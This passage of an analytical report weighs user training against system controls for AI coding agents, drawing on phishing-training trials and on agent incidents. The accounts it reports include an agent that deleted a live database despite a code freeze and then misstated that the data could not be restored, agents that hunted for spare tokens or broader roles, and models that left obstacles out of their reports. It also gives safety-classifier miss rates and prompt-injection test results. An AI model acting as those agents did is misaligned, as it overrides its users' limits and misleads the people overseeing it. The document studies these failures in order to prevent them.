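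Finally, chat trials provide little evidence about whether an agent would follow the better instruction, because a chatbot answers in one step, while an agent can stray from its instructions over fifty steps. On the other hand, an agent may act on a misunderstanding for an hour, so teaching users to fill each gap in their instructions could help more than it did in the classroom. We can't tell from these trials which effect is larger.

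A trial now under way may show how much the effect of training depends on motivation. In *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, Keskar (2026) plans to randomise up to 1,000 students learning economics among four groups: no AI, AI alone, AI with a ten-minute training video, and AI with the video and a bonus payment for good prompts. The researchers will assess both the prompts students write and their results on a closed-book exam. The trial is due to end on 18 December 2026 and has no published results yet. If students offered the bonus write much better prompts than those who only watch the video, the video taught them something they would not otherwise have bothered to use.

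## What phishing-awareness training achieved

Phishing researchers have run the kind of test that is missing for training in instruction-writing. They sent simulated phishing emails to employees who were doing their normal work and didn't know when a test was coming, then counted how many fell for them. In two of the largest trials, researchers randomly chose which employees would receive lessons. The lessons slightly reduced clicks in one trial, but employees who received them clicked more in the other.

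### How employers train staff and count clicks

Many employers combine two kinds of training. All staff must complete an annual course, usually a set of online videos and quizzes about phishing and other threats. Only people who fall for a simulated phishing email receive the second kind, called embedded phishing training.

In a simulated phishing campaign, the employer or a contractor sends employees an email that imitates a real attack, such as a notice about a traffic ticket with a link to the details. Researchers call the story in the email a lure. When someone clicks the link, software records the click and opens a web page with a lesson. In a trial, the control group sees something uninformative instead. Some campaigns also record whether the person entered a password or reported the email to the security team.

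Clicks are an imperfect measure of danger because security software sometimes opens links automatically, which can look like a click, and many people who click go no further. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at an American university clicked on 12.5% of simulated phishing emails but submitted login details in only 3.0% of the cases where the campaign asked for them.

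### The trial at UC San Diego Health

The most detailed evidence comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which analysed eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns that UC San Diego Health sent to more than 19,500 employees in 2023.

The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. After clicking on a phishing email, two groups saw a plain page of advice and two got an interactive exercise with questions. In each pair, one group got a general lesson and the other got a lesson about the email they had just fallen for. The control group saw an error page. The campaigns used ten emails, and employees received them in one of four orders, so the researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of an unusually convincing email.

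Employees in the groups with lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. This is an absolute difference. Averaged over the ten emails, the click rate was 13.76% in the control group and 12.04% in the other four:

13.76 − 12.04 = 1.72

The relative reduction was 9.5%, according to a statistical model of the odds of clicking that adjusts for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures. The programme prevented about one click for every 58 emails.

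People have misreported this result. UC San Diego's press release, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, gives the reduction in the likelihood of clicking as 2%, which sounds like a relative figure. In its response to the study, Proofpoint, which supplied the embedded lessons, attributes the 1.7% to annual courses.

The annual course had no visible effect. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year earlier. However, every employee had to take the course, so there was no untrained group, and the comparison would not show a benefit that lasted all year. Ho and colleagues assume that any benefit would fade, because earlier studies found that security knowledge does.

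The choice of email mattered far more than the embedded training.

| Subject of the email | Control group clicked (%) | Groups with lessons clicked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4 | 18.3 |
| Dress code | 30.0 | 27.1 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0 | 30.8 |

The last column is a simple average of the four groups. Training cut clicks on the login-account email by two-thirds but barely changed clicks on the vacation-policy email. A more convincing story raises an attacker's click rate by much more than training lowers it.

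The 1.7 points probably understate the lessons' effect on people who saw them, because the comparison includes many employees who had never clicked and so had never seen a lesson. Only 9.7% of employees had clicked at least once by the end of the first month, and 56% by the end of the eighth. But an employer pays for the whole programme, so the 1.7 points are the right figure for a budget.

More than half of the visits to a lesson ended within 10 seconds, and people completed the lesson in only 24% of all visits. They don't seem to have tired of the lessons, because the completion rate was 23% on the first visit and 24% on later ones.

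Employees who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received the exercise but hadn't finished one. But people chose whether to finish, and those who did were probably more careful with email anyway. Ho and colleagues counter that finishing the plain page brought no improvement, although careful people would presumably have finished that too. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because finishing the exercise meant answering every question, and fewer people did it (16% to 24% of visits, compared with 24% to 33% for the plain page). Those who finished the exercise may therefore have been more careful than those who finished the plain page.

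### Trials that found no benefit, or harm

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an experiment at a company of 56,000 people whose business ranges from logistics to finance. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A randomly chosen half were taken to a training page if they fell for one, but did not have to read it, and the other half were given no training.

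The half with training clicked 3,593 times and the half without clicked 3,087 times. Each half received about 59,000 emails, so the click rates were roughly 6.1% and 5.2%. The 0.9-point difference is about half the size of the one at UC San Diego Health, where the trained users clicked less often than the untrained ones. More people in the half with training also clicked on two or more emails (801, compared with 647).

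A questionnaire suggests that one reason may be that the training page made employees feel protected, and so less careful. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 employees completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a smaller trial by much of the same team, found that embedded training helped a little. But according to Ho and colleagues' summary, people who got the lesson did no better than people who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists, which a single sentence can do.

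Hydari and colleagues found some further evidence of harm when they analysed 17 campaigns that a university ran among 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. Most of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click, perhaps because of their jobs. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so they can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of clicking without consequences.

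People repeated their mistake more often when the next email used the same tactics, such as urgency. Lessons that explained why the person had fallen for the email and urged them to report the next one nearly eliminated the increase, while lessons without these features left it at about 6 points. Nobody randomised the design of the lessons, so other differences between the campaigns may explain part of the result.

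*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested training that people completed in advance. At an American financial technology company, 6,023 employees watched lectures and took a quiz, another 6,026 did the same plus interactive exercises, and 462 had no training until the study was over. All 12,511 then received one simulated phishing email. The click rate was 10.5% with training and 9.8% without.

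The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The control group had only 462 people, so a simple 95% confidence interval for the effect is wide. It runs from about 2.1 percentage points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more, a range that includes the 1.7-point benefit at UC San Diego Health. The trial shows fairly clearly that the exercises added almost nothing to the lectures, since the click rates were 10.4% with the exercises and 10.6% without.

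In the detailed results, training may also have helped people resist the most convincing emails. But if the company spread the emails evenly, only about 170 people without training received one of those, and training showed almost no benefit against the most convincing email at UC San Diego Health.

### Warnings and reports

Two other measures worked much better in the study by Lain and colleagues. The company put a short warning at the top of some simulated phishing emails, saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees clicked 3,964 times without a warning and 1,427 times with one, a reduction of almost two-thirds. A longer warning that gave reasons was not significantly better. The effect might be smaller in real use, because only simulated emails carried these warnings, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

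The company also added a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees kept using it throughout the 15 months, and 68% of their reports were correct. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attack reached 100 employees, somebody would probably report it within five minutes. In the last five months, the reports helped identify 252 real phishing campaigns, with 28,830 emails in total. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department about one and a half emails a day to check by hand.

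One employee who reports a phishing email can protect the others if the security team removes it quickly enough, but the team may have little time. In the trial by Rozema and Davis, 17 emails were both clicked and reported. Nine of them were reported before the first click, typically about half an hour before.

### Why other studies look more favourable

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues, who developed embedded phishing training, followed 515 people in a field study published in 2009. Those who had seen a lesson still benefited 28 days later, and a second lesson reduced the risk further. This is evidence that embedded training can work, but four weeks is a short time for a programme meant to protect people all year.

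Studies with longer follow-up found that the gains fade. Ho and colleagues cite several. In one, by Reinheimer and colleagues (2020), people did better on security tests just after training but fell back to their earlier level within months. In another, the improvement from one session had disappeared after a month.

Other favourable results come from comparing the same workforce before and after training. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. *Spotlight on Phishing* (2021) also reports that click rates fell steadily over about a year.

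However, the 20 companies had no untrained group for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the fall was due to training. The emails changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. An employer can improve its figures just by sending emails that are easier to spot. At the company that Rozema and Davis studied, the click rate was 15.0% for hard emails and 7.0% for easy ones, so switching from hard emails to easy ones would have more than halved it even if employees had learned nothing.

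Tóth and colleagues also credit the training with the fact that about 70% of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. Chance alone could produce a figure like that. About 5.1% of the emails succeeded, and each employee received at most ten. Suppose that everyone had a 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails, and that nobody learned anything. Then the expected shares are:

never caught: 0.949¹⁰ = 59%

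caught exactly once: 10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹ = 32%

Of the 41% who fell for at least one email, 78% (32 out of 41) would have done so only once. Some employees are more susceptible than others, which would lower that share towards the reported 70%.

Figures from companies that sell training have the same weakness. KnowBe4, one of the largest, publishes an average click rate of 4.1% for customers with an established programme, and Tóth and colleagues use this figure as their benchmark. The figure comes from the customers' own simulated campaigns, with no untrained group for comparison, and KnowBe4 has an interest in the result.

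Laboratory studies usually have a control group, but their participants pay far more attention to the training than employees do at work. In one study that Ho and colleagues cite, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training. At UC San Diego Health, most people left the training page within seconds.

Much of the favourable evidence also measures what people know or intend rather than what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on End-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training, not all of it about phishing. On average, training improved outcomes by 0.75 standard deviations, a substantial effect, and improved knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes by 1.02. But Cybersecurity Dive quotes the researchers as saying that changes in behaviour "can only be observed minimally". According to their summary on the website Leiden Security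 and Global Affairs, 48 of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions and 33 measured behaviour, in some cases by asking people what they did.

Few studies measure real attacks. Ho and colleagues mention a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea, in which those that spent more on security training had fewer incidents. Incidents are the outcome employers care about, but organisations that spend more on training probably also spend more on other protection, which could explain some of the difference.

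The randomised workplace trials deserve the most weight because they measured behaviour and included untrained groups for comparison. Together, they suggest that ordinary phishing training has almost no effect, or perhaps a small benefit.

### Whether ignoring the advice is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice may be acting sensibly. Following the advice takes everybody's time, while the attack it prevents affects only a few. If one user in a hundred falls victim each year and loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Ho and colleagues cite Herley's paper among others when they suggest that staff closed the lessons because security was not their main concern.

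An employer may reasonably want more caution than its employees would choose for themselves, because the person who clicks on a phishing link often doesn't bear the loss. Rozema and Davis mention a series of attacks in 2022 and 2023 that compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations and cost the casino company MGM Resorts an estimated $100 million. But the employer also pays for the time employees spend in training, and it should weigh that expense against only the losses that training prevents. If training prevents one click in eight, most of the losses remain.

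Herley's argument is also much weaker against advice that takes little time to follow. Using a button to report an email takes a few seconds, compared with an hour for training videos.

The same arithmetic can show how much care an instruction to an agent deserves. In the editor sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, users ran into 0.132 failures per message, and better instructions might have prevented 18% to 25% of them. That is one preventable failure for every 30 to 42 messages. If each takes ten minutes to put right, extra care is worth

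0.132 × 0.18 × 600 = 14 seconds per message

on the lower estimate and 20 seconds on the higher one. On the command line, where failures per message were rarer and a smaller share was preventable, it is worth only 3 or 4 seconds. The ten minutes is an assumption, and the failure counts leave out everything that users didn't notice, so these figures are rough.

In twenty seconds, a user can add "only on my laptop" but can't write sixty words. The time worth spending also depends on the stakes. If a mistake would lose a team a full working day, even a 1% chance of it justifies almost five minutes of care. Writing a full specification every time takes more effort than most tasks justify, so users would be right to ignore a course that teaches them to do it.

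### How far the comparison with instructions holds

Agent users have more reason to follow good advice than people reading email, who never find out what they avoided by deleting a phishing message. Someone who writes a vague instruction usually has to fix the result, and a clearer instruction can save them time the same day.

Users also get more practice, which might slow the kind of forgetting seen in programming students after their prompting exercises. But they learn only from the failures they see. If an agent opens a confidential file but still writes a good report, the user will conclude that the instruction was fine, so practice is a poor substitute for training about limits.

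Phishers also change their lures, and at UC San Diego Health the click rate varied by almost 30 percentage points depending on the lure. Teaching users to name the target in an instruction should stay useful for longer than teaching them to spot a fake invoice, because nobody is deliberately making employees' tasks harder to describe.

Training people to instruct agents seems likely to meet the same low engagement. Someone whose agent has just deleted the wrong branch will want to recover it, and will probably close a page of advice as quickly as the hospital staff did. Making a course compulsory ensures that people finish it, but not that they pay attention. Ho and colleagues note recent evidence that neither mandates nor rewards made phishing training more effective. An employer could instead teach people during their own tasks, when they can use the advice immediately.

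How much harm a single mistake can do decides whether a modest improvement is worth having. Suppose an attacker sends the login-account email to 100 employees. Training had its best result on that email, cutting the click rate from 3.4% to 1.1%. If each employee decides independently, the chance that at least one of them clicks is:

without training: 1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰ = 97%

with training: 1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰ = 67%

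One click on a phishing email can be enough to let the attacker in, so preventing two-thirds of the clicks removes less than a third of the risk. Agent failures usually only waste the user's effort or reduce their trust, and the harm from each is separate, so preventing a tenth of these failures prevents about a tenth of the harm. An effect that would be disappointing in phishing training could therefore be enough to justify training users to write better instructions. The exceptions are actions such as deleting a production database, where one bad instruction among thousands can do most of the year's damage. Employers should expect training to reduce that risk no more than it reduces the risk from phishing.

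The phishing studies also suggest that instruction-writing courses may help less in everyday work than their test scores indicate. Those courses raised scores on exercises that people knew were tests, and phishing training also produced its best results under that condition. The drop from tests to everyday work may be smaller for instruction writing, because people writing an instruction are already thinking about the task, whereas a phishing email arrives while they are thinking about something else. No study has measured the difference.

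The report button may be the most useful idea to borrow. If one programmer reports that an agent has deleted branches on the shared server, an administrator can block that action for the whole team, including people who never took a course. Reporting would work less well for failures that nobody notices, and employees would need to know that they wouldn't be blamed for their instructions.

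## Changing the system instead of the user

Blocking deletions on the shared server takes one change to a permission setting. Specialists in workplace safety have long preferred this kind of fix over training.

### The hierarchy of controls

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency, ranks five ways of protecting workers from a hazard. Elimination comes first and removes the hazard, for example by changing a process so it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from people. Administrative controls, which include training, change how people work. Protective equipment, such as gloves, comes last.

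The first three rank higher because they need little effort from workers, whereas training and gloves help only as long as workers and supervisors keep up the effort. Engineering controls tend to cost more at first but less to run, especially when they protect many people. Eliminating or replacing a hazard is easiest at the design stage and can be very hard afterwards.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, ranks safety measures similarly, with designs that make a mistake impossible at the top and staff education near the bottom. If a syringe for oral medicine doesn't fit an intravenous line, a tired nurse can't inject the medicine into a vein by mistake.

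The CDC bases its ranking on "general effectiveness" and cites no trials that compare the levels, so the ranking is a rule of thumb, and a poorly designed barrier may still help less than a good training course. The phishing trials provide limited support for the ranking. A short warning on suspicious emails cut clicks by almost two-thirds in the trial by Lain and colleagues, while lessons had little or no benefit in the largest trials.

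The ranking also prompts people to ask whether a task is necessary, which they tend not to do after an accident. Safety+Health, a trade magazine, describes an incident at a sampling station after which the investigation focused on training, protective equipment and the station itself. Nobody may have asked whether the worker needed to take the sample. In the branch example, GitHub can automatically delete a branch from the server once the team merges its pull request. A team that turns this setting on has much less reason to let an agent delete anything there.

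The table applies the ranking to the agent that cleans up branches, with the strongest control first. The match with CDC's levels is loose because CDC wrote them for physical hazards.

| Control | In the branch example | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| No unneeded access | The agent's credentials can read branches on the server but not delete them | Elimination |
| Separate test and live systems | The agent works on a copy of the repository | Substitution |
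| Deletions that can be undone | The server keeps deleted branches for a month | Engineering |
| Limits enforced by software | The server refuses to delete any branch whose name starts with "release" | Engineering |
| Clarification requests | The agent asks whether to delete the server copies too | Between engineering and administrative |
| Confirmation prompts | The harness shows each delete command and waits for approval | Administrative |
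| Training | The programmer learns to write "only on my laptop" | Administrative |

### Taking away the means

The first four controls work whatever instructions the programmer wrote, even if the agent ignores them. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it takes too much initiative, it misjudges what its action will affect, an attacker has hijacked it, or it pursues a goal of its own. Blocking the action helps in all four cases, but a better instruction mainly helps in the first two.

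Withholding access works only if the agent can't find another way in. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer's settings and files for other access tokens. In another case, described in Anthropic's announcement of the new default, someone asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent reached for a role with full administrative control. An administrator therefore has to remove spare credentials as well as give the agent ones with limited access.

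Credentials also have to enforce the separation between test and live systems, because agents in the experiments by Ji and colleagues were barely more cautious when they saw signs that a system was live.

Making actions reversible limits the damage from mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. It can also save time. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets the agent edit files inside the project without a safety check, because programmers can review those edits in the project's history. But publishing a confidential file can't be undone. For such cases Anthropic added "hard denies", which are actions that auto mode should never approve. By default they include sending code or passwords to outsiders, and an organisation can add rules that hold even when one of its users asks for the action.

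The evidence for these four controls comes from incidents and reasoning. There seems to be no experiment measuring how many agent failures they prevent. Removing access hardly needs an experiment, since an agent without permission to delete server branches can't delete them. It is less clear how much useful work the same restrictions would prevent.

### Letting the agent ask

When an agent asks for clarification, the user still has to answer but doesn't have to foresee what the agent will need. Three groups of researchers have measured how much asking helps. Each group hid part of the information in a task and let the agent question a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing facts.

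*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 everyday tasks, such as returning a shirt, in simulated versions of apps like Amazon and Spotify. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains 285 incomplete versions of longer tasks from existing tests of agents. The rows marked "tools" below come from a test in which agents use outside data services, and the rows marked "code" come from one in which they repair real software.

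| Test and model | Success with full information (%) | Success with a gap and no answers (%) | Success when the agent could ask (%) | Runs with a question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5 | 78.1 | 12.8 | 41.8 | – |
| LHAW tools, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| LHAW tools, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| LHAW code, GPT-5.2 | 88 | 69 | 91 | 81 |
| LHAW code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 | 79 | 79 | 11 |

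In AppWorld-UL, asking won back a little under half of the success that the gaps had cost:

(41.8 − 12.8) ÷ (78.1 − 12.8) = 0.44, or 44%.

The true share may be slightly higher, because a run in which the agent could ask questions counted as a success only if the agent also asked every necessary one. Pu and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, which is more lenient than real use. They also picked tasks that their main models could already solve, which explains the scores of 100%. On the code tasks, GPT-5.2 appears to do better with a gap than without one, but the two figures weight the original tasks differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing on those tasks, probably because it rarely asked.

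Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed that obstacle in *Ambig-SWE* by requiring agents to ask questions. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 software bug reports and gave the originals to a simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports, and Llama 3.1, a weaker model, reached 54%. Some of the remaining gap may be hard to close by asking, because an agent also has to use the answers. Chen and colleagues saw agents get a correct answer and then forget an earlier part of the request.

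When questions were optional, the models in Ambig-SWE rarely asked any unless the system text encouraged them to. The next table shows how often each model needlessly asked about a complete report and how often it failed to ask about a shortened one. The neutral text allowed questions if anything was unclear, and the strong text described them as critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: needless (%) | Neutral: missed (%) | Strong: needless (%) | Strong: missed (%) |
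|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 81 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 57 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 caught far more gaps but asked needless questions when requests were complete, Llama asked questions almost regardless of the request, and Qwen never asked any. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates themselves are out of date.

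Somewhat newer models still asked too much in some runs and too little in others. Pu and colleagues had an AI judge read the runs that contained questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of these runs and too little in 21%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too much in 8% and too little in 31%. In AppWorld-UL, 9% to 20% of the questions in successful runs asked for something other than the hidden facts, compared with 53% to 60% in failed runs, although some of those questions may have been reasonable.

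Developers can also train a model to judge when to ask for clarification. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question in response to 86% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether a question was needed 84% of the time.

An agent that asks questions can help with problems that training users can't prevent. In a third of the simpler AppWorld-UL tasks, the request turned out to be impossible, for instance because the larger shirt the user wanted was out of stock. The user couldn't have known that when writing the instruction.

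They are less dependable for an instruction like "clean up the old branches", because "the old branches" is vague. Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" can cause an agent more trouble than leaving the detail out, because the agent tends to make a confident guess when an obvious omission might have led it to ask.

Questions may not bring out prohibitions either. Answers about missing constraints raised Claude Opus 4.5's success on LHAW's tool tasks from 37% to 78%, but barely helped in AM-Bench. The term "constraints" covers different things in the two tests. In LHAW, they include thresholds and filters that the agent needs to get the right answer, such as what makes somebody a "top" customer. Many of AM-Bench's were bans on opening confidential material, which an agent can break and still finish the job.

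All three experiments also gave the agent a user who replied at once and knew the answer. Real users may be in a meeting, or may not know that the server keeps its own copies.

### Approving each step

A confirmation prompt shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for approval. Claude Code used to require this by default for commands and file changes. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative, it reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts; the more recent figure is 97%. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve, though the approval rates alone can't prove this.

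Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may be more careful at work. But even if people at work refused three times as often, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

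Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. They may pay more attention to plans, or plans may contain more to object to. Either way, a programmer is probably better off approving one list of fourteen branches to delete than fourteen separate delete commands.

Auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, a second model that judges whether an action is safe and authorised. Rules first let through actions that can't do much harm, such as reading a file. The classifier then makes a quick yes-or-no judgement on the rest and reasons at length only about those it flags. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in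 a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Adding human review would have stopped few more, because people caught only 6 of the 116 the classifier missed.

In Anthropic's earlier tests on real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If errors are independent, a job with 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongly blocked action (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), which usually means the agent has to retry. The classifier also let through 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

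Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions.

All of these figures come from the company that sells the product, though outside firms ran some of the other tests. In one of those, Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack agents running in auto mode by planting text in what they read. No attempt succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested. Auto mode accounts for only part of this result, since just 0.09% of attempts succeeded with the safeguards off.

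The user's wording still matters because the classifier checks it for permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words as authorising more than they did. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that risky actions may get through when the user's intent is ambiguous. A precise instruction therefore helps both the agent and the classifier that checks the agent's actions.

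### Writing the instruction once

Much of what a course would teach users to write could go into the system prompt or a project file instead. In Ambig-SWE, a single passage that more strongly encouraged Claude Sonnet 4 to ask questions cut the share of gaps it missed from 44% to 18%. Pu and colleagues got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing how the system prompt described the user's availability. The model asked 124 questions over 300 runs when the prompt described a busy executive, and 266 when it described a user sitting beside the model. The answers raised its average score by 16.7 points in the first case and 25.6 in the second.

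Standing instructions can also improve an agent's final report. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests the November 2026 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions. All Codex users benefit without having to learn to ask whether anything went wrong.

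The wording of the instruction matters here too. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), eight current models worked on research and business projects for a scripted client who saw only the agent's replies. A reply failed if the client couldn't understand it from what they had already seen, if it was in the wrong language, or if it didn't answer the request. More than half of the replies failed, mostly because the agent mentioned material the client had never seen or used labels it had made up. Replies after long stretches of work failed most often, at a rate of 70%.

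| What the researchers changed | Unusable replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52 |
| A message listing what the reply must contain | 43 |
| A second model rewrote the reply to the same requirements | 36 |

A notice that only described the reader did not reduce the failure rate. For employers writing standing instructions, "remember that our staff are not engineers" is easier to write than a list of requirements but apparently does much less. Another AI model judged the replies, and its judgments matched those of the majority of five human readers 82% of the time. The study measured whether people could use the replies and did not measure whether the agent had done any damage.

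An employer can attach such a message to every task, so it doesn't depend on users remembering their training. But it doesn't guarantee that the agent will comply. McMillan's agent followed a simple standing rule only about two-thirds of the time.

Standing instructions also need upkeep. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that the new model writes more concisely by default, so OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts that ask for concision. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to review their AGENTS.md files to keep needless text from building up. One person can make these changes for a whole team, whereas trained users would each have to unlearn the old advice.

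### What the controls cost

The CDC says the best engineering controls don't make the work harder, and users can't interfere with them. Permission prompts do make the work harder, and users can bypass them. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code on the command line had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A weaker control that users leave alone may protect them more than a stronger one that most of them work around.

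Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it runs, and an administrator can make it the default for a whole organisation. It may also save time. At companies that adopted it, its users completed about 25% more pull requests than other users, though this may be because keener programmers switched first.

Isolating the agent takes more work. Claude Code can run inside a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little harm. Anthropic calls this safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. If a team cuts off the shared server completely, the agent also can't publish its finished work there.

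Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They are more likely to stay alert if they review a few actions a week instead of dozens a day.

### What stays with the user

A designer can block an action that is always wrong, but can't know what a particular programmer wants at a given moment. When the simulated user in AppWorld-UL refused to answer, GPT-5.5 could explore every app but still completed only 12.8% of the tasks, because only the user knew the missing facts.

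Most of the gaps in the branch request don't have to be the programmer's job, however.

| Gap | Who can best close it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should delete branches on the server | Employer | Credentials that don't allow it |
| The team keeps its release branches | Employer | A rule on the server, repeated in the project file |
| Which branches are finished | Agent | Checking the pull requests on GitHub |
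| The agent should show a list before deleting | Developer or employer | A standing instruction |
| What the programmer wants the clean-up to achieve | User | The instruction, or an answer if the agent asks |
| An exception only the programmer knows about | User | The instruction |

The last gap is the hardest to close without the user's help. Suppose the programmer wants to keep one finished branch because it contains code they plan to reuse. GitHub shows the branch as merged, no team rule protects it, and the agent has no reason to ask about it. The programmer has to mention it in the initial instructions or notice it on the list of branches to be deleted before approving the deletion.

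## Who is responsible when an agent fails

After an agent has done damage, someone can nearly always think of an instruction that would have prevented it. If the agent deleted branches on the shared server, the programmer could have written "only on my laptop". Protecting a branch full of unfinished work would have taken a different instruction. No request can rule out everything that might go wrong, so every request looks underspecified to someone who knows what did. A fairer test is whether a competent user, knowing only what this user knew at the time, would have included the missing instruction.

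Where the blame falls matters in practice because organisations tend to fix whatever they blame. A firm that blames the instruction will probably run a training course and may leave the agent's credentials unchanged. Companies assigned blame very differently in three publicised incidents.

### Replit: a ban the software could not enforce

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for people who build business software, was making an app with Replit's agent. Replit lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so nothing in the app was supposed to change. According to SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the instructions prohibited further changes without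 explicit permission.

After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually.

The agent could reach the live records because Replit apps used one database for both testing and real customers. Replit confirmed this in its announcement of the fix, which PulseAugur quotes. SaaStr wrote that this may have been the customer's fault, but that the team never imagined the two would be the same database. It also wrote that a true freeze was impossible to enforce on the platform at the time.

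In a post that NDTV reproduces, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He did not blame the instruction. He offered a refund and promised an investigation. Replit began separating test and live databases automatically, improved its tools for restoring data and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. According to *Development and production*, in Replit's current documentation, the agent works on the development database and, for most apps, can read live data only through a read-only copy.

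The agent ignored a limit that Lemkin had stated repeatedly, so a writing course could have done little to prevent the failure. He was missing information about Replit's design, and the company removed the hazard for all its customers without asking them to write anything.

### PocketOS: a token with too much power

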